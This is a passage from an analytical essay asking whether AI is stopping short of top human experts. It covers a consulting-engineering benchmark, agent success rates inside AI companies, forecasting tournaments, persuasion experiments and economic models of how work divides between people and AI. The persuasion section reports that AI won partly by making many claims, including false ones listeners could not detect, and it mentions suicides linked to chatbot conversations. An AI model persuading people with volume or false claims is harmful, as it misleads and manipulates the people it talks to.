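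Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.56, and resolved 14 of the 95 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a lower average but resolved 15. GPT-6 Astra resolved 9. Together, the 13 set-ups tested resolved only 30 different tasks.

To find out where the models went wrong, Yang and colleagues wrote up to four versions of the instructions for the 20 original tasks.

| What the instructions contain | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
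|---|---|---|---|
| The real problem, the rules that apply and how the result will be scored | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| The real problem only | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| A vague request that points the right way | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| The customer's original request, which may be for the wrong thing | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Having to discover the rules caused nearly all the loss, lowering the three models' scores by 0.28 on average. Making the request vague, and then possibly wrong, lowered scores by only another 0.04, which could be chance. Yang and colleagues had expected the wrong request to do the most damage, because an agent that trusted it would build the wrong system. They suggest that once a model has to look for the rules, it also finds out what the customer really needs. Leading models therefore seem fairly good at spotting a problem nobody asked them to solve, if the company's documents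 and staff contain the clues, but they are worse at finding every unstated requirement.

Finding the requirements did not guarantee a good result either. On 23 tasks, Opus 5.5 learned every key fact the staff could supply, but its system delivered at least 80% of the experts' improvement on only 10 of them. Part of the weakness is therefore in ordinary engineering. The models were designing a whole system to fit one company, which is harder than fixing a fault someone has already described.

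The count of 14 depends heavily on the penalty for using staff time. Before that penalty, 40 of the systems that Opus 5.5 delivered reached 0.8, as did 36 of GPT-6 Astra's. Nobody told the agents that asking questions would lower their scores, and they asked ten or more per task. An experienced consultant would know without being told that busy managers lose patience, so the penalty reflects a real skill. But Yang and colleagues had to choose its size, and a smaller penalty would have made AI look much better.

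No human score is available yet to compare with these. The experts' solution is a poor substitute because they knew where they had hidden the difficulties. They also worked on the benchmark for more than 10,000 hours, or over 100 hours per task, while each AI run had at most 150 minutes and $8 of computing. Yang and colleagues are now collecting results from industry experts who start with only the customer's request. A typical engineer might score 0.8 or 0.4, so the present results don't show whether Opus 5.5 does better or worse than such people.

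### Engineering inside the AI companies

Benchmarks like these have to imitate a workplace, but AI companies can also count how often agents succeed in their own workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed staff-assigned research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

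| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned which tasks suit agents, and it would understate the improvement if they began assigning more ambitious tasks.

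Agents failed more often on longer tasks, but length doesn't seem to be the main reason for failure. If agents failed at a steady rate per hour, doubling a task's length would lower a 46% success rate to about 21% (0.46 × 0.46), well below the 35% that OpenAI found. The kind of work made a larger difference, even within one company's engineering. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

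The researchers valued the agents despite these failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But in interviews they criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas the report examined from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

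Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

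These numbers each count something different, so ranking the three companies by them would be a mistake. A single sentence of guidance could be enough for a code change to count toward Google DeepMind's 88%, while an OpenAI agent fails the test if anyone has to step in at all. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that took agents four to eight hours, though an agent that needs only one correction in that time is still doing most of the work.

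The three figures also don't come from comparing AI agents with people. New engineers need steering too, and good companies have a second person review even a senior engineer's changes. To find out which level of engineer the agents match, a company would have to give the same tasks to junior, senior and leading engineers and count how often each group needed help.

Some of the work left to humans is checking, because a scientific program can pass its tests and still calculate the wrong quantity. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners, in which agents updated and sped up old scientific programs. Much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying the results, because the agents could not judge whether the science was right.

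### A lasting limit or the usual delay

These gaps could be early signs that AI will stop short of the best experts, since most professional judgement gives AI no reliable score to learn from. Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If Ord is right that some expertise takes years of real events to acquire, AI may also take a long time to match experts in the most senior work.

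But AI has often trailed people on a benchmark shortly before passing them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored close to zero on Mercor's accounting tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and the leading models of autumn 2026 scored full or nearly full marks. The same may be happening on FDE-Gym, where GPT-5.5, in use by June 2026, averaged 0.03 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.38.

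The record for programming is longer. METR found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a second experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) judged the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. *Planned Obsolescence*, whose author now works at METR, made forecasts for software engineering in January 2026 and soon found them much too conservative. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

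Most of these examples involve checkable tasks, so they cannot show that the same will happen in open-ended work. FDE-Gym is better evidence that it might, because it shows how to make part of such work checkable. Its customers are simulated, but a computer can measure whether a delivered system improves their business. Developers could use thousands of similar simulations for reinforcement learning. Moonshot's Kimi model trained on 1,700 tasks in the programming experiment. The same number of simulations would cost about $17 million, at 100 hours of expert time per task and an assumed $100 an hour, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

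An AI trained this way might surpass the experts who built the simulations, because the score measures business results and the formula for U allows an AI to improve them by more than the experts' solution does. But the experts decide what can go wrong in the simulation and what each member of staff knows. An AI could become excellent at finding the kinds of requirement they thought to include and still miss one that only a few people in the industry would recognise.

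The usual delay therefore seems the better explanation for work like software delivery, where somebody can measure the result within weeks or build a convincing simulation. AI will probably pass typical professionals there soon, if it hasn't already. This is less certain for the advice in EuroExec. No one measured whether any of the recommended plans would have worked, so training on similar questions would teach a model to satisfy the experts who wrote the checklists. A developer could learn from the real outcomes of such plans, but a company tries only one plan at a time and seldom finds out how the others would have gone.

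The human results for FDE-Gym could provide the first useful test of whether AI stops short of the best experts in this kind of work, if Yang and colleagues recruit some of the industry's best engineers and publish each person's result.

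## Forecasting and persuasion: how much room is left above the best people

The success of a forecast or an argument is easier to judge than that of business advice, because events usually settle a forecast within months and listeners can say at once whether they have changed their minds. Both activities also have recognised human champions to compare with AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named them as two areas where people already do about as well as possible. In spring 2026, the best human forecasters were still level with AI or slightly ahead of it. In persuasion, AI had clearly beaten trained people, though on a slightly different task from the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

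### What they predicted

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting elections and other geopolitical events. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this especially true of people who work in teams and have basic software to help them. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

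The last phrase is important because Narayanan and Kapoor complained that listeners in earlier tests of AI persuasion had little or nothing to lose. In one test, people could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. They also admitted that both predictions needed to be more precise, because it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

### Ignorance and chance

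Forecasters usually grade yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, the squared penalty from the earlier rain example, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 60% chance of re-election when the best possible estimate from the available information is 80%. The penalty is 0.16 if the government wins and 0.36 if it loses, which averages 0.20 over many such questions. Someone who said 80% would average 0.16, so 0.04 of the forecaster's average penalty is due to ignorance and the rest is irreducible uncertainty.

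Nobody ever sees the 80%, because the election happens only once. The score doesn't show how much of the penalty came from ignorance and how much from chance. The surest way to show that good forecasters had room to improve is to do better on the same questions.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has five times matched a team of its best human forecasters against a team of the best bots, which are programs that search the news and ask language models for a probability. The fifth tournament ran from January to April 2026. Ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions and combined each team's forecasts into one. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was

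100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave it)

A negative score means the professionals did better than the bots. If the professionals gave an 80% chance to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 means the bots gave it 79%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
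| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In 2026 the professionals' lead was small enough that it could have been luck. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Comparing individuals is less reliable, but nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

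This was a close test of the prediction because AI competed against a team of trained people on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, although many were about business, technology or sport. The interval makes a large lead for the bots unlikely, so the prediction held in spring 2026.

The professionals' lead may not have lasted much longer. The bots made no clear progress against them in the first four tournaments, then nearly closed the gap in less than a year. Most of the leading bots used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. The spring 2026 results would have looked much the same whether AI was about to level off at the human limit or pass the professionals.

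ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, showed a larger gap. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year and were projected to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a later projection of mid-2027. The date may have moved because the last part of the gap is the hardest to close, or only because the institute had more data.

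*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, reports that people took first and second place in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, and that a bot made by the company Preseen came third. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the spring's leading people and two of its leading bots were in the top ten again.

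Preseen also claims that its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. A bot could do this without being more accurate than the best people, because it can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week and bet before anyone else corrects them. Alexander concluded that the best bots and the best people were too close to rank, but guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

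### Estimating the room above the best forecasters

Daniel Reeves argues that forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. In 2010 he and several colleagues found that prediction markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. If people betting their own money barely improve on a formula that uses each team's record, most of the remaining error is probably chance.

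In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), Alexander answered Reeves by pointing out that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable, for example with salary caps that keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage was still small in those games, with a typical error of 13.0 against the formula's 13.5.

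Alexander has better evidence from Metaculus, where most questions are about world events. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the professionals there average about 0.12, an improvement of 0.13. The markets in the football study improved on 0.25 by only 0.04. World events are evidently more predictable than football, but that doesn't show whether anyone could predict them better than the professionals do. The dispute is over how much of the remaining 0.12 is due to the professionals' ignorance.

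Alexander also had an AI agent repeat the 2010 study with recent bets. It reported almost the same result, which would support Reeves, since far more money is now at stake in these markets. But Alexander could not follow the agent's reasoning and does not vouch for it.

To estimate the limit, Alexander used a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, Metaculus professionals score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He then asked how high AI could score if its final lead over the best people were as large as some earlier advance. The last column of the table applies to an event that will happen but that a market of very good human forecasters gives a 50% chance.

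| If AI's final lead is as large as the advance from | AI's highest score | Chance the AI would give |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| The best chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

The chess estimate uses handicaps. The best programs can now give a top player an advantage of about 2.4 pawns and still compete evenly. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he takes to be three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes that the best possible forecaster would lead Samotsvety by three times as much as Samotsvety leads the professionals.

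Much of this is guesswork, as Alexander says. He used rough arithmetic and help from AI to work out some of the scores on the scale. Samotsvety's 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer thought 40 more realistic. With 40, the same reasoning would lower the second estimate from 65 to 45. The tournament results and the errors in the 2010 study are firmer, but neither shows how good a forecast could be. The estimates depend most on which past advance they copy, and no data can settle that choice. Alexander thinks AI is about 70% likely to go far beyond the best people.

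Even these modest gains might be enough to refute the prediction. On Metaculus's scale, giving 54% instead of 50% to something that happens is worth 7.7 points, and giving 62% is worth 21.5, slightly more than the professionals' lead over the bots in spring 2025. Few people would have called that lead meaningless. AI's average lead would be smaller, though, because many questions have probabilities far from 50%, which leaves less room for improvement.

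### Persuading strangers

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change in opinion with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

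| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

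Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect of each of 275 people, and even the best, a debater, was 4 points below the AI average. Few other studies have compared AI with people so near the top of their field.

### Why slowing the AI down produced a tie

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI and see how much each of their past chats had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have said at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points (2.5–5.7).

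The researchers also tested an AI limited to the length and speed of human replies. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

With much less room for facts, the restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners' ratings fell most for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Across all the groups of people and versions of AI, those that made more claims changed more minds. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

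AI therefore seems to win by getting more material into the conversation, and reply for reply it was no more convincing than the best debaters. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made only four or five. They tied with an AI that made about 12, so each of their claims was probably more persuasive. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

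Human slowness clearly mattered in these chats, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that it is irrelevant in most areas. It mattered partly because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also prevented the debaters from using prepared answers. A file of ready-made facts is the sort of simple tool that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted people to have, but nobody has tested how much of the gap it would close.

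### Donations and self-interest

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the chat, each listener could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, a difference of 14.7p (11.3p–18.1p).

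This does not test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. The donors gave up only a tiny amount of money, for a cause that many people support willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised the £20 test for the same weakness. In a proper test, AI and skilled human manipulators would each try to persuade people to do something that harms them, such as handing over a password or accepting a bad contract, and researchers would compare their success. Researchers could hardly run such a test ethically with real losses. *ai is not normal technology* cites suicides linked to long conversations with chatbots as a sign that AI can lead people to harm themselves. These cases are a serious reason for concern, but they do not show how AI compares with a trained person.

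The experiments do count against the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit in persuasion. In text chats with strangers, AI changed opinions roughly 50% more than elite debaters did. Its advantage might be smaller, or absent, when people speak face to face or when the listener already trusts the persuader.

Most of the persuasive effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI ahead by 1.5 points (0.5–2.4). Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign would probably have to talk to the same people repeatedly to benefit much from AI's advantage, and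 nobody knows whether the effects of repeated chats would accumulate.

### Picking winning ventures

A third case combines forecasting with business judgement. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared human and AI forecasts for 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. AI models compared every possible pair of projects and predicted which would raise more, as did 346 managers recruited online. Three investors with business degrees ranked all 30 projects without using any technology.

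The researchers then measured the correlation between each ranking and the money the projects raised, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Neither averaging many forecasts nor combining people with AI did better than this model alone.

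The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 projects. A larger problem is that nobody knows who is best at this task. Metaculus picks its professional forecasters using years of scored forecasts, but no such record exists for predicting crowdfunding totals, and three investors are too few to represent the best. The result shows that there was a lot of room to improve on experienced managers, but there might have been much less room to improve on a specialist who had practised on hundreds of Kickstarter projects.

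That may be why AI's lead was much clearer here than in the Metaculus tournaments. The Metaculus professionals have made thousands of forecasts and seen how they turned out. Managers rarely get such feedback, and even elite debaters usually learn what judges thought of a speech, not how much it changed a stranger's opinion.

### Telling a limit of the task from a limit of the AI

If it is barely possible to score higher than the best people, AI systems built in different ways should all level off at about those people's score, and newer models should not do better. If the limit is in the AI, some people will keep scoring higher than the AI systems, which proves that higher scores are possible. The spring forecasting results fit neither pattern yet, because the bots were still improving and the professionals' lead was too small to be certain.

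Disagreement between forecasters offers a quicker test. Two forecasters who both give the best possible probability must give the same number. If one says a and the other says b, the Brier score of their average forecast is better than the average of their two scores by

(a − b)² / 4

whatever happens. If the two are equally accurate overall but often disagree, pooling their forecasts is therefore certain to beat both, and neither can have reached the limit.

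The professionals and bots of spring 2026 disagreed. The width of Metaculus's interval implies that their scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points, the difference between giving the actual outcome a 50% chance and a 60% chance. With a gap of that size, pooling their forecasts would guarantee a gain of 0.0025, about 2% of the professionals' 0.12. So there was some room for improvement on both teams, but this test cannot show that there was much.

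Agreement between AI and the best human forecasters would not prove that they had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, because they could share the same mistakes. But further tournaments should settle the question fairly soon. Alexander expects to have a good idea within a year whether AI is levelling off near the best people, and a decisive answer within two.

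## How work divides between people and machines

If AI stays slightly below the best people in a field, employers have reason to use both, with AI handling most problems and people taking the few it can't solve. The value of those people depends on how often they get a problem that they can solve and AI can't. Economists had a theory of this long before modern AI, because firms also have to decide how to divide problems among employees when some know more than others.

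### Passing the hard problems up

People often can't tell how hard a problem is until someone has tried it. A firm that sent every problem to its best expert would waste most of the expert's time on easy ones. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) showed that it makes more sense for ordinary workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists. In a hospital, for example, junior doctors treat most patients and call a consultant about the others. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy.

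*The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) estimated that hierarchies raised lawyers' output by at least 30%. They also widened the pay gap. A lawyer at the 95th percentile earned 4.8 times as much as the median lawyer, compared with an estimated 3.7 times without hierarchies.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this theory. A simplified version of their model shows what happens to an expert as AI improves. Suppose problems range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. AI solves everything up to a, and the expert solves everything up to 0.95. She has time to look at 100 problems a year. AI tries each problem first and passes up the ones it fails on, which are a share 1 − a of the total, so

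problems she can support = 100 / (1 − a)

solutions she adds = 100 × (0.95 − a) / (1 − a)

If AI solves every problem with a difficulty up to 0.8, it passes one in five up to her, so she can support 500. Of the 100 problems that reach her, she solves the 75 with a difficulty below 0.95 but not the other 25.

| AI solves up to | Problems she supports | Solutions she adds | Problems that defeat both |
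|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.94 | 1,667 | 17 | 83 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 0 | 100 |

Between 0.8 and 0.94, the number of problems she supports more than triples, but her own contribution falls by more than three-quarters. At 0.94, five in six of the problems she looks at are beyond her, and she cannot tell which until she has tried them.

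### Why the best people can gain first and lose later

The expert's contribution falls at every step in the table, so she gains from getting AI assistants but not from getting better ones. Suppose working on a problem from the start takes her four times as long as looking at one that AI has already tried. Alone, she could take on 25 problems a year and solve about 24. With AI at 0.8, she adds 75 solutions a year. With AI at 0.94, she adds only 17 and would do better working alone, provided there are more problems than AI has the capacity to attempt. If AI could also have attempted the 25 problems she works on alone, her work on them would add only a quarter of a solution a year.

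An expert who already had human juniors may also gain. In Ide and Talamàs's model, good juniors are scarce, so they can demand a share of what the team produces. Copies of an AI are so plentiful that their owners can charge only what a copy would earn working alone, and the expert keeps everything she adds.

Strong professionals do worse than the elite. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a person who knows exactly as much as AI always loses, because employers can rent the same ability at AI's price. The people who gain know either much more or much less than AI. Beginners gain if AI is good enough to give them cheap help with problems they could not solve. An AI that matched strong professionals and stopped there would therefore tend to hurt those professionals and help the people above and below them. If AI can only give advice, not do the work itself, Ide and Talamàs find that the least skilled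 benefit most and the elite benefit less, although total output is lower.

They also find that the most knowledgeable people gain from AI that can work by itself, unless it can solve every problem, in which case they lose. This depends on the assumption that the best person can solve every problem. Such a person would add 100 solutions a year whether AI solved 80% of problems or 99.9%, because they could solve any problem AI passed on to them. If the best person could solve only 95% of problems, the loss would be gradual and begin much earlier.

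Small differences between experts can also become important as AI improves. When AI solves problems up to 0.8, an expert who solves them up to 0.99 adds 95 solutions, while the expert in the table adds 75. When AI reaches 0.94, the better expert still adds 83, but the other adds only 17. The ten best people in a profession might therefore prosper for years after AI has made the next hundred nearly redundant.

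The example assumes an endless supply of equally valuable problems. If there were only 500 a year, AI at 0.94 would leave 30 of them, and the expert would solve 5 of those and have most of her year free. In a version of the model where AI can attempt every problem, everyone who knows less than AI becomes unemployed. But the hardest problems may also be the most valuable. The expert's 17 solutions would be worth as much as the earlier 75 if each earned four and a half times as much.

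### When better AI makes people more useful

A single scale of difficulty also hides how uneven AI's abilities are. A legal problem might require searching 10,000 documents, which AI does better, and judging how a judge will react, which the expert does better. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) therefore gives each problem two kinds of difficulty, with AI ahead of people on one and behind on the other. It shows that people can become more valuable when AI improves at its weaker skill.

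Suppose AI passes 100 of every 500 problems to a human expert, who solves 60 of them. AI then improves and can solve 10 of those 60, along with 30 of the 40 that had defeated both. It now passes her only 60 problems in every 500, and she can solve 50 of them. If she has time for 100 problems a year, she can take all the problems AI passes on from about 833, up from 500, and she solves about 83 a year instead of 60. AI has taken over some of the problems she could solve, but she spends far less time on ones she can't.

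Researchers often measure the human contribution by comparing a team of people and AI with AI alone. In this example, that gap would shrink from 12% of problems to 10%, even though an hour of the expert's time would be more valuable than before. Ide and Talamàs cite an experiment by Merali, with more than 500 professionals and 13 AI models, in which the gap narrowed as the models improved. The narrower gap does not show that the professionals' time had become less valuable.

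The expert benefits only if she and AI can't combine their partial solutions. If they could, she would already be solving the problems that need both skills, and better AI would only take work away from her. The benefit is also temporary, because once AI has removed the hopeless cases, any further improvement leaves fewer problems that she can solve and AI can't.

### When slower people are still worth paying

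Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, look at which questions the best people should work on if a company can rent as many AI "geniuses" as it likes. In their model, questions lie at different distances from what people already know. Routine workers can only extrapolate from known answers, and beyond a certain distance they are no use. Geniuses can answer anything, but distant questions cost them more effort. The value of a genius's answer is

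1 − c × d²

where d is the distance from existing knowledge and c is higher for a less efficient genius. Suppose c is 1 for a person and 2 for AI. At a distance of 0.1, the person's answer is worth 0.99 and AI's 0.98. At 0.5, they are worth 0.75 and 0.50. A company with few human geniuses should therefore give them the most unfamiliar questions, where they are furthest ahead. Agrawal and colleagues expect companies to leave routine workers in their old roles at first and to replace them completely later, if AI is nearly as efficient as the best people.

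The model assumes that AI geniuses are never more efficient than human ones, so it covers only cases where the best people stay ahead or AI matches them. If AI were more efficient, the same formula would put people furthest behind on the most unfamiliar questions, and elite scientists would be least useful at the frontier of knowledge, where the model now places them.

People who are worse than AI at everything may still have work because of comparative advantage, but that work may not pay a living wage. Suppose a dollar of computing produces either 10 analyses or 50 letters, while a person takes an hour to produce either 1 analysis or 10 letters. Each analysis takes the place of 5 letters if AI does it and 10 if the person does, so the person should write the letters. But AI could write the same 10 letters for 20 cents, so no employer would pay the person more than 20 cents an hour.

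People who are slower than AI but better have a stronger position when mistakes are expensive. Suppose AI drafts a contract for almost nothing and makes a serious mistake 2% of the time, while a senior partner makes one 1% of the time but takes five hours at $1,000 an hour. The partner's $5,000 fee is worth paying if a mistake would cost more than $500,000. If AI's error rate falls to 1.1%, the partner is still better, but a mistake would have to cost more than $5 million to justify the fee, and few clients have that much at stake.

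People may also keep their jobs because they do a part of the work that AI cannot speed up. If AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project takes 28% as long as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only five times faster. The remaining 20% is the bottleneck, so the people who do it, such as a technician who runs an experiment or an official who has to approve one, become more valuable whether or not they are especially talented.

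This already seems to be happening in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking AI's output.

### Do people and AI do better together?

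These models assume that problems go to whoever can solve them. In practice, people often have to decide when to overrule AI, and they are not very good at it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working separately. Teams tended to do better than either partner when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions.

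A second opinion can make decisions less accurate. Suppose AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor is right in 80. Both are right in 74, only the AI in 16, only the doctor in 6, and neither in 4. The doctor's choice affects the result in the 22 cases where just one of them is right. Always following the AI would get 16 of those right, so the doctor improves on it only by choosing correctly more than 73% of the time. A doctor who chooses correctly 60% of the time lowers the total from 90 to about 87. As AI gets better, it becomes harder for the doctor to help.

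The AI in those experiments was much weaker than today's, but the 2026 test of Kickstarter forecasts fits the same pattern, since adding people did not improve on the best model.

Chess has the longest history of teams that combine people and computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3, because the programs cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They won largely because they were good at deciding which program to consult and which lines to examine more deeply.

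For some years, a person's skill at working with programs could matter more than skill at chess. That changed when the programs became so strong that a person who overruled them was usually wrong. The success of teams of people and programs in 2005 was therefore a poor guide to how long such teams would last. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs, and nearly all of its top-level games now end in draws.

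### How far AI can replace expertise

Companies would need fewer specialists if AI could make any intelligent person as good as one, even if the AI could not work alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this idea with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute data science tasks, designed so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone. Half had ChatGPT and some training in using it, while the others learned to use resources such as the programming site Stack Overflow.

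The ChatGPT group scored higher by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, but overall they did not match data scientists who worked without AI. Consultants in the group who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but remained far behind on prediction. The model is now several generations old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about 2026. The difference between consultants with and without coding experience may last longer, because it concerns what a person needs to know to use AI's help.

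A later experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, suggests why such knowledge matters. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists planned and then wrote articles for the company's website, normally the web analysts' job. With AI, all three groups planned equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists did not. The technology specialists cut parts of AI's drafts that they took for padding, including invitations to sign up or buy. One admitted they had "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

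The technology specialists seem to have made AI's work worse because they could not recognise what was good about it. A better model might fix this just by writing drafts that need no editing. The specialist's remaining value would then depend on whether anyone could still improve those drafts.

### One engineer and 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun shows how much one expert can do when a computer handles most of the checking. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

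1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. They tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, and at least two others, which saw only the code and not the writer's reasoning, looked for reasons why it would fail.
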